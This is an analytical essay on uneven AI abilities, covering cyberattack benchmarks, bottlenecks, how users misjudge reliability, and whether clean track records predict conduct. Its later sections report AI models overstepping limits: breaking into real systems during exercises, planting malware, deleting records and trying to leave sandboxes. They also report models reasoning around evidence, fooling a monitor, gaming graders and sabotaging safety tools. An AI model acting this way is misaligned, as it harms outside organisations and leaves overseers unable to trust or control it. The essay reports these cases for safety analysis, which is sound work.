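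An earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. For a chain of 32 equally hard steps to succeed 30% of the time, each step has to succeed about 96% of the time. A break-in is therefore a long project, but having many stages doesn't prevent AI from completing it. All the stages happen on computers and require related skills, so a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the rest. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted more than 42 hours, and whatever makes AI lose track of what it is doing in other work didn't prevent it from finishing.

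Even AI's strong hacking ability has limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests that include real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". A well-protected target might therefore withstand it, though Irregular tested the older of the two models that beat AISI's network.

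OpenAI treats skill at cyberattacks as enough on its own for severe risk. It places a model at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if the model can attack many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. Neither condition requires the model to be able to run a business or load a dishwasher. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with the rating.

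### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

A weakness can also disappear suddenly. Mollick discussed this in One Useful Thing in December 2025, using "bottleneck" to mean a weakness that keeps AI from completing a task it is otherwise good at.

One of Mollick's examples concerns Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence shows. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of these reviews in two days, which would normally take about twelve years of work. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to deal with the gaps. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors. Someone designing a system from a list of the stages of a review might easily have overlooked the need to email authors.

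The AI had trouble with email because it lacked access, which people could give it in an afternoon. It hardly lacked the ability, since language models can write a polite request. People who rely on an AI's dependence on them should ask whether it can't do something or whether nobody has connected it yet. Developers have to train a new model to remove a real inability, but a busy office manager can grant access without thinking about safety at all.

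Some bottlenecks would remain even with a very capable AI. Mollick notes that if AI came up with ten times as many good ideas for drugs, clinical trials would still need real patients and time to observe them, and American regulators would still require human review. The bottleneck would move from finding drugs to approving them. These limits come from biology and law, and they restrain an AI as long as people enforce the law and read what they approve.

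Mollick also borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical systems. Hughes used it for the single technical or social problem on which progress often stalled. When engineers solved that problem, the whole system could move forward.

In the stage model, ten kinds of job might all resemble the five-stage plan and depend on the same weak ability. An AI that succeeds at the weak stage 10% of the time will finish about one job in ten. If its developers raise that rate to 80%, it will finish nearly eight in ten, though they have improved only one ability. Perfecting the other four instead would have gained them almost nothing. Developers therefore have good reason to work on whatever ability is holding their models back, and Mollick thinks this is why mathematics improved quickly.

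Mollick's example in 2025 was slide presentations. AI could already read sources and summarise them, but it had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google had a model that drew clear images with correctly spelled text, the same AI could draw each slide as a picture, in almost any style. Robotics seems to have had a similar jump in 2026. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as good at using computers, including 3D design software. Observers wondered whether its better grasp of space would carry over to robots. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five rounds it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

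Weaknesses that look like separate barriers may share a cause. Someone who relied on poor spatial reasoning to keep AI away from circuit boards, car parts and robot arms would have lost all three protections with one release.

### Tools, other models and people

People can use a model that is weak at one stage of a task, without waiting for a better one, if something else can do that stage. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a separate controller that could already move the robot. The factory trial worked in much the same way, with one DeepMind model keeping track of the job and another moving the arms and hands. Testing any of these models alone would not have shown what the combination could do.

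*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, goes further, suggesting that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot, or any other device on the internet, as a tool. For now, language models are slow to issue commands, and established robot systems may be more reliable. The essay suggests that people will probably overcome both limits.

An AI can also continue work that another AI started. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target. Two models that would each get stuck at a different stage might complete the plan together. RAND concludes that tests should include active defenders, who would make it harder for one model to leave a half-finished attack for the next.

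People can also supply the abilities an AI lacks. RAND's novices want to attack something but lack the skill. They can provide the goal, the money and the common sense, and the AI can provide the expertise. The argument from dependent specialists assumes that the people an AI needs would notice trouble and refuse to help, but these people want the attack to happen, so the AI's complete dependence on them doesn't protect anyone else.

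Other helpers may not know what they are helping with. A courier who delivers a sealed box does not know what plan the delivery belongs to. Even if a request looks suspicious, an agent that can ask many people needs only one of them to agree. If each person has a 3% chance of agreeing, asking 100 people gives a 95% chance of at least one yes. But refusals can set the agent back, just as failures did for the agent that kept trying, mainly because people who refuse may also report the request. If each person who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting it, and a report ends the plan, the chance of success falls to about 13%.

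The relevant ability is therefore that of the whole system, including the tools, other models and people an AI can reach. This reliance also gives people more ways to restrain the AI without changing the model. They can take away a tool, require a human signature for payments, or make it easy for couriers and clerks to report odd requests. However, cutting off one supplier may only help temporarily. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading ones. It later found a smaller gap in tests of cyber ability, but cautioned that this doesn't predict whether such models will match the most recent jumps.

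### Which harms dependence restrains

Dependence gives little protection against harms that can be completed entirely on a computer, such as stealing a company's research, because they make little use of the abilities in which AI is currently weak. The company relies instead on its own security, its staff and the safeguards on the model.

An AI's dependence on people protects more against harms that require physical action. A plan that involved building equipment in an unfamiliar workshop would require tasks that robots still do badly, so the AI would have to recruit people, and some of them might report it. This protection is weaker if a willing person is already in charge of the plan.

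Weak abilities offer the most protection against an AI that tries to take control and keep it. Such an AI would need electricity, replacement chips and repairs for years, and would have to correct its own mistakes while people were trying to stop it. It couldn't discard failed attempts and start again. Present systems look poorly equipped for this, which fits the version of McMahon and Slantchev's model in which an agent that could easily seize power has no reason to do so because it couldn't cope afterwards. This protection would shrink if people handed over power stations and supply chains to AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

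The points above concern only whether a plan succeeds, but a plan can do damage even if it fails. Suppose the first three stages of the five-stage plan shut down a hospital's computers, and the weak fifth stage is collecting a ransom. The hospital has a 97% chance of losing its computers, even though the criminals have only a 10% chance of collecting the ransom.

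## Whether people can tell where an AI is reliable

The calculations about the five-stage plan treated the AI's chance of success at each stage as known. In practice, somebody has to find it out. Employers have a similar problem when they hire. They can't watch a candidate do every part of a job beforehand, so they judge from a degree, an interview and perhaps a small project. This works tolerably well because people who are better than average at one mental task tend to be better than average at others.

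Suppose two skills have a correlation of 0.5. If a candidate stands z₁ standard deviations above the average on the first, the best guess for the second is

expected z₂ = 0.5 × z₁

Someone two standard deviations above average at mathematics should therefore be about one above average at, say, reading charts. Individuals will vary, but if scores follow a normal distribution, only about 12% of such people would be below average at the second skill, compared with half of all people. An employer who hires one of them without testing the second skill will usually get someone who is at least average at it.

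The same inference would have failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored two standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and one below it in visual puzzles. With a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in a hundred with that mathematics score would do so badly on the puzzles. The correlation comes from people, and there is no particular reason to expect it in a system that acquired its skills differently.

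The gap can appear within a single task. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) describes asking leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with draggable pieces, then usually filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the page let someone practise endgames. Newer models may well no longer make this mistake, as Mineault and colleagues expected.

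### Consultants and GPT-4

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name tested whether professionals notice when they have crossed it. It took place in 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. After the consultants did a practice task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

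About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those who didn't and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher.

The rest had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews with company insiders changed the right answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of human guidance.

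| Group | Correct answer | Coherence of the advice (out of 10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

On average, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Graders who didn't know the correct answer still found their advice more persuasive, even when it was wrong. Managers often treat a clear, well-argued report as a sign that its author has understood the problem. With GPT-4's help, a consultant could write one without understanding it. The training didn't help people see where the model would fail and may have made them trust it more, though the difference between the two AI groups could be chance.

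The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 would struggle with it. The result shows that skilled people can misjudge where the frontier lies in their own field, but not how often they do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that two groups of consultants who engaged actively with the tool, each in a different way, navigated the frontier better than those who used it passively.

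Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. A current model would probably solve the brand problem, but we wouldn't know whether consultants can spot the problems it would still get wrong. Later studies have looked at parts of that question, such as what people conclude from an AI's mistakes and how consistent newer models are.

### What people conclude from an answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely the model was to get another one right. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other. When people did change their estimates, the changes were regular enough for software to predict.

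Those habits can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If their questions are split equally among the three subjects, it will get a third of them wrong. The same user would give the first model only arithmetic questions, and it would get them all right.

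Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern among real models. Larger models did better on the questions people chose to give them when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a short exchange had made people overconfident. These models are now old, but the finding is about how people draw inferences, which changes more slowly than the models do.

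People may also learn too little from the mistakes they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

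The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates people had just seen, using the tool was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, so the bids fell much less than the value did. (Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.)

Bids depended little on which diagrams the tool had got wrong. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Most employers would worry far more about an accountant who couldn't add than about one who made mistakes on a complicated tax return. Anthis and colleagues suggest that strange errors matter less than whether users can learn their pattern. People readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are also uneven, because they know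 exactly what a calculator can do.

### Why a good average can mislead

Most AI systems lack the clear limits of a calculator. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans explains how this hurts users. He compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The AI is accurate close to what it has learned and has to guess in between, and its guesses get worse as the gaps widen, just as planks sag more when the pylons are further apart.

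Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under their feet is therefore

(0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Because of it, a test that samples each span equally will make the bridge look safer than it feels to the person walking across.

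In Gans's model, the average squared error within a span is proportional to the span's length. If a perfect answer is worth £1 and errors on a span of X metres cost £X/6 on average, a task on a 2-metre span gains the user an average of 67p, while a task on an 8-metre span loses them an average of 33p.

- A user who judges the AI by the average span expects to gain 17p per task.
- If that user gives it every task, they actually lose 13p per task.
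- A user who knows where the long spans are, and does those tasks some other way, gains 13p per task on average.

The same AI is thus harmful to one user and useful to another, and the only difference is that the second knows where it works. The general formula for the error a user meets is

average error = (1 + CV²) / (6λ)

where λ is the number of pylons per metre and CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their average. The CV of this bridge is 0.6, so its unevenness raises the average error by 36%. If the pylons stood at random, CV would be 1 and the error would be double that of an evenly spaced bridge. Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern halves the error but leaves CV unchanged. The user still spends 80% of the journey on the longer spans, which may be why models keep surprising people even as their average scores improve.

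Gans's result assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over the range of possible tasks. Common requests are probably also common in training data, so many users may mostly ask for things the data covers well. For them, an average score would be less misleading, or might even understate the AI's reliability. Gans's warning applies best to people with unusual work.

### Learning where the long spans are

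Users can learn where an AI is reliable by trying it and checking the results. Gans models a careful user who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about, and who assumes that similar tasks have similar error rates. After t tests, the user's uncertainty about the least familiar kind of task shrinks roughly in proportion to

γ / t

where γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the AI's reliability across all tasks. If γ stayed the same, twice as many tests would halve the uncertainty. But γ grows with the number of tests, and it grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways, such as subject, length and format. For a very rough pattern of reliability, the formula implies that halving the uncertainty takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and 64 times as many if they differ in five. People can therefore learn a narrow routine quickly, while open-ended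 work may go on surprising them for years.

Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the theorem guarantees only that systematic testing will reduce uncertainty at least this fast. It doesn't rule out a faster method. Ordinary users will probably be slower, because few of them will test an AI on work where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Caution creates a further problem, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose an AI mishandles a company's invoices and the staff stop using it for them. A later version may handle invoices perfectly, but the staff have no reason to find out. Gans assumes that new versions never get worse at anything. If they can, a company's experience with the old version may also lead it to trust the new one too much.

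### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test designed to find the weak spots of the leading models. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in groups of four close variants.

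The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and given four attempts they could solve every family. When a model had to get all four variants in a family right on all four attempts, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, they made at least one mistake in about 19 of the 136 families. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between what it could solve and what it solved every time was 80 percentage points.

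These figures are partly encouraging because the mistakes bunch together. If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61% of families. The real figure is much higher. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than with text. A user who knows this can check the AI's reading of pictures and worry less about its calculations.

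Kelly and colleagues kept a question for the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd in such a capable system, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. It does show how little a single trial can prove. An employer who saw a new assistant count the mugs correctly wouldn't think to ask three more times.

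### Better models are better at most things

Although an AI's abilities are uneven, models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others too. The correlations are strong enough for statisticians to extract a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of how models differ in performance. For example, Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor at both mathematics and visual puzzles, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at both breaking into networks and controlling robots.

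Models' failures seem to follow an order as well. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested AI agents on realistic office work and found that weaker models struggled with fundamentals, while stronger models' failures came mostly from a lack of common sense.

A general factor is compatible with abilities that are very uneven by human standards. The table shows the scores of three imaginary models in standard deviations from the human average.

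| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +1 | −2 |
| Medium | +2 | −1 |
| Large | +3 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is perfect because every improvement in mathematics comes with an equal improvement on the puzzles. Yet each model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at puzzles, so all three have the same jaggedness index, 1.5. Someone who knew the two smaller models' scores could predict the large one's puzzle score exactly by subtracting three from its mathematics score. Relying on a human correlation of 0.5 would instead give a prediction of +1.5, well above the actual score of 0.

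Inferring one skill from another can therefore work for AI, if people base the inference on other AI models. It works best for comparing models that differ greatly in size or age. The leading models in any month have similar general ability, so their particular strengths matter more when choosing between them. The usual gap between two skills can also change suddenly, as it seems to have done when GPT-6 Astra came out with better spatial reasoning. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions whose answers can be marked, so a high general score is weak evidence of good taste or sound strategy.

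### When a track record is enough

A track record is most useful when the new work closely resembles the old, someone has checked the old results, and the model hasn't changed. The booking company's software agent could meet all these conditions. If it makes 300 similar changes without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on such changes is below 1%. A new employee might need a year to build that record, but an AI could do it in a day on a test system, and the result would apply to every copy of the same model with the same tools. So although AI needs more testing than a person does, the testing can take much less time. The company would have to repeat the tests when it installed a new version.

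Giving an AI longer tasks requires more care, even when the subject stays the same. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Mineault and colleagues calculate that the 80% time horizon on software tasks is about 20% of the 50% horizon for models since GPT-4, but only 4% for people. Suppose an AI and an engineer both succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks. On these ratios, the AI's success rate would fall to 50% for 15-hour tasks, while the engineer's wouldn't fall that far until 75 hours. A manager who lengthened the AI's assignments as quickly as a promising engineer's would soon be giving it work that it often failed.

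When the kind of task changes, the company should test the AI on the new task itself, with several versions of each problem and several attempts at each. It could test less if the AI reliably flagged its own mistakes. But as of July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still counted calibration, the ability to match confidence to accuracy, among people's advantages over AI. Mineault and colleagues report notable progress on separate systems that predict when another AI will succeed, and users might eventually be able to use these to decide which tasks to check.

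None of this helps much with the five-year strategy. The directors can't mark a practice version without knowing what the right strategy would have been, and by the time they find out whether the first plan worked, the model that drafted it will probably have been out of use for years.

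## Whether good conduct in weak areas predicts conduct in strong ones

Directors who can't tell whether a strategy is good might still accept one from an adviser they trust. With a human adviser, they would ask how that person had behaved in earlier jobs. They would care most about the jobs in which the adviser could have gained from misconduct, because behaving well when there is nothing to gain from misconduct doesn't prove much.

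Some people behave well only while they lack power. According to Nautilus, power frees people from depending on others, so they can ignore other people's concerns and pursue their own goals. This could mean that power changes people's characters, or that it lets people who were already selfish show it. The difference matters for AI because some of the ways power might change a person, such as a growing sense of entitlement, may have no counterpart in a machine. Yet any agent with aims of its own might behave well only because it has no opportunity to do otherwise.

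### Experiments with real power

The best experiments on this question give people power over real money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points, which were worth money, and each follower received 190. A leader could give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 at a total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders could also gain 150 points at a cost of 180 to the followers.

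In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how often leaders enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The middle column gives estimates from a statistical model, and the right column gives raw shares of the leaders' choices.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
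|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Extra options made leaders greedier in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the Swiss one. Even the effect of extra options is fragile, since it lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders whose groups had been too small to guarantee anonymity. The leaders in their experiment also answered questions about moral dilemmas before dividing the money, which may have made them think about ethics.

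More power meant more temptation in these experiments. The fourth option paid three times as much as the third, and a leader who took 50 points from three followers cost each of them only 20. Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's choice with a simple model. Let l be what a leader gains from each step of greed, and θ the discomfort of each step beyond what the group thinks acceptable. The leader breaks the norm if

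l > θ

The model assumes that θ, the discomfort of breaking the norm, falls as power grows. If each step beyond the norm gains a leader £10 but feels as bad as losing £12, the leader will keep to the norm. Once power reduces that discomfort to £8, the leader will take everything available. Another leader might have felt only £8 of discomfort all along and kept to the norm because there was nothing to take, so nobody could tell the two apart before their promotion.

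In a longer experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% endorsed taking extra points at the followers' expense. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions. After the first five, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the most profitable option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty behaved better at the start, but there was no sign that extra power affected them less.

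Power may not make everyone worse. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. This would be encouraging if AI developers could instil something like a strong moral identity, but given the Swiss honesty scores, the result may depend on which trait researchers measure.

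In many other studies of power, researchers asked participants to remember a time when they had felt powerful, instead of giving them actual power, and then watched what they did. This method is called priming. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common priming methods failed to change participants' sense of power or their concern for their reputation. *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat a study of power and mixed feelings. The experiments with real money are better evidence, though they involve students and small sums.

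### What ten clean cases are worth

People tend to gain several kinds of power at once. A promoted manager, for example, gets a budget, staff and confidential information at about the same time. An AI with uneven abilities may already be far better than its overseers at one kind of work, while they would still catch any misconduct in another.

Suppose the booking company's agent also negotiates with suppliers, and is so bad at bluffing that they would see through any lie at once. Its honesty in negotiations could come from good values or from its inability to lie well. The same agent codes well enough to hide a back door that the engineers would miss. If it never does, the company learns more about its values than it does from the honest negotiations.

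A little arithmetic shows how much more. Suppose that a sound agent behaves well 98% of the time when it has a real opportunity to gain from misconduct (the other 2% are blunders), and that an opportunist does so 60% of the time. Ten clean cases then favour soundness by

(0.98 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 135

to 1. A director who had thought the two kinds of agent equally likely should now be more than 99% sure that this one is sound. A director who had thought an opportunist nine times as likely should be about 94% sure.

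In the supplier negotiations, an opportunist has nothing to gain by lying, so it behaves as well as a sound agent. Each clean case therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by 1, and even ten thousand of them would not change the directors' estimate.

A misdeed is much stronger evidence about an agent than a clean case. If a sound agent misbehaves in 2% of cases and an opportunist in 40%, a single misdeed divides the odds that the agent is sound by 20. Nine clean cases and one misdeed would then favour soundness by only about 4 to 1.

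### How a clean record can mislead

The figure of 135 to 1 is right only if the ten cases are independent, the opportunist can't tell which are tests, and somebody would notice any misconduct. All three conditions are doubtful for AI.

| Ten clean cases | Odds in favour of a sound agent |
|---|---|
| All are real opportunities | 135 to 1 |
| Only three are real opportunities | 4.4 to 1 |
| The opportunist has a 50% chance of recognising each as a test, and then behaves well | 7.6 to 1 |
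| The same, with a 90% chance | 1.2 to 1 |
| There is a 20% chance that the opportunist is biding its time in all ten | 4 to 1 |
| Overseers catch only a tenth of misdeeds | 1.5 to 1 |

Ten copies of an AI that resist temptation may all be following one decision, whereas ten human employees would each have made their own. More cases of the same kind won't expose an opportunistic AI that is waiting for a bigger prize, and they are weak evidence against one that misbehaves only rarely. If an opportunist would misbehave 5% of the time, it would take about 158 clean cases to reach odds of 135 to 1 that the AI isn't one.

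OpenAI describes another way many clean test results could share a cause. A model may learn to predict what its grader will reward and do that, whether or not its designers would approve. OpenAI compares this to software that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning the signs of disease. Such a model might seek approval for its own sake or to keep some other aim from being changed. Either way, its good behaviour would depend on what it predicts the grader will reward, so even a thousand tests with the same grader would reveal little about what it does when nobody is grading.

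As the last row of the table shows, it is hard to learn from an AI's conduct in its strong areas. An AI that far outclasses its overseers has real opportunities to misbehave, but the overseers may not see whether it takes them. The most informative cases are those where an agent could expect to go unnoticed at the time, but people later find a reliable way to check what it did. For instance, the booking company could ask specialists to review a sample of last year's code.

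### Break-ins during cybersecurity exercises

In 2026, an accident provided roughly this kind of evidence. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran for between 10 and 34 hours without the safeguards that normally block such work.

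Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model checked at length whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

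In July Anthropic treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that their conduct was reckless.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether false beliefs had caused the conduct by rerunning the episodes from various points with altered evidence. If so, correcting the belief should have stopped it. When they gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its conduct when they made it clearer that the systems were real, though it acknowledged a greater risk of harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier history,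 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise, so nothing suggests that the models were pursuing a private scheme. Opus 4.7 seems to have acted mainly from poor judgment combined with great skill, which is close to the Golem problem. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because it seems to have combined poor judgment with bad priorities, like those of a builder who damages the neighbours' houses to finish on time without wishing to hurt anyone. It gave too much weight to finishing the task and then misread whatever stood in the way.

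The model's earlier record had given no warning of anything this serious. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but presumably very few of those sessions offered the same opportunity.

Monitoring can also miss misconduct. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's description of everything as simulated. Without the model's reasoning in the transcript, the monitor flagged about half.

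### Comparing two strong areas

Anthropic then built simulations to compare its models. In one, it recreated the hacking exercise and counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, it gave the models ordinary software and data tasks and counted attempts to escape the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in.

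| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in ordinary coding |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Across these eight models, the correlation between conduct in the hacking exercise and conduct in ordinary coding is only 0.22, even though hacking and coding are closely related skills. Without Mythos 5, it is −0.26. Eight models are too few to establish a correlation, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, but someone who had seen only Mythos 5.1's perfect score in ordinary coding would have had little idea how it behaved in the hacking exercise.

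The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Recognising the test may have made these models behave worse, rather than better as people usually fear, because they treated harm in a simulation as acceptable. This is dangerous because a model used to simulations may mistake the real world for another one, as the real incidents show.

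### When misconduct spreads

Training an AI to misbehave in one area can affect its conduct in seemingly unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice had no such effect. The misconduct also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

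In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), more than 95% of a small model's answers were acceptable before it was further trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterward, more than 40% were misaligned. Bad answers were usually most common on questions about safety and harm, and less common on questions about everyday relationships.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven. The study compared a model's internal activity before and after the extra training. If a new question had originally produced activity similar to that produced by the training questions, the training tended to change the activity for both in similar ways. Misconduct may therefore spread between tasks that produce similar activity in the model, and people can't easily tell which tasks those are, because they may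 seem as unrelated as car repairs and bank robbery.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthens something like a character that the model learned from its original training data. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it improved the behavior of misaligned models.

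Good conduct can also spread. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning in other situations, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

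Even so, good conduct in one area can coexist with bad conduct in another. The Decoder reports that researchers used standard safety training to try to correct the experimental model from 2025 that had cheated on coding tasks and gone on to sabotage safety tools. Afterward, the model seemed well behaved in conversation but was still misaligned when programming. Its conversation would have been a badly misleading guide to its conduct in programming, the area where it was most capable.

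All these models had received unusual training, and the effect may be weaker under ordinary conditions. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice, in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports some misalignment from similar cheating outside a company's main training process. The experiments give more reason to treat misconduct in one area as a warning about others than to treat good conduct as a guarantee.

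### What strong areas can show early

Developers can study how an AI uses an advantage over people in its strong areas before it has such an advantage everywhere. They can see whether it accepts failure when a task is impossible, and whether it stops when it learns that it is causing real harm. They can also rerun the same episode with different evidence, which nobody could do with Idi Amin's career to find out what would have kept him loyal.

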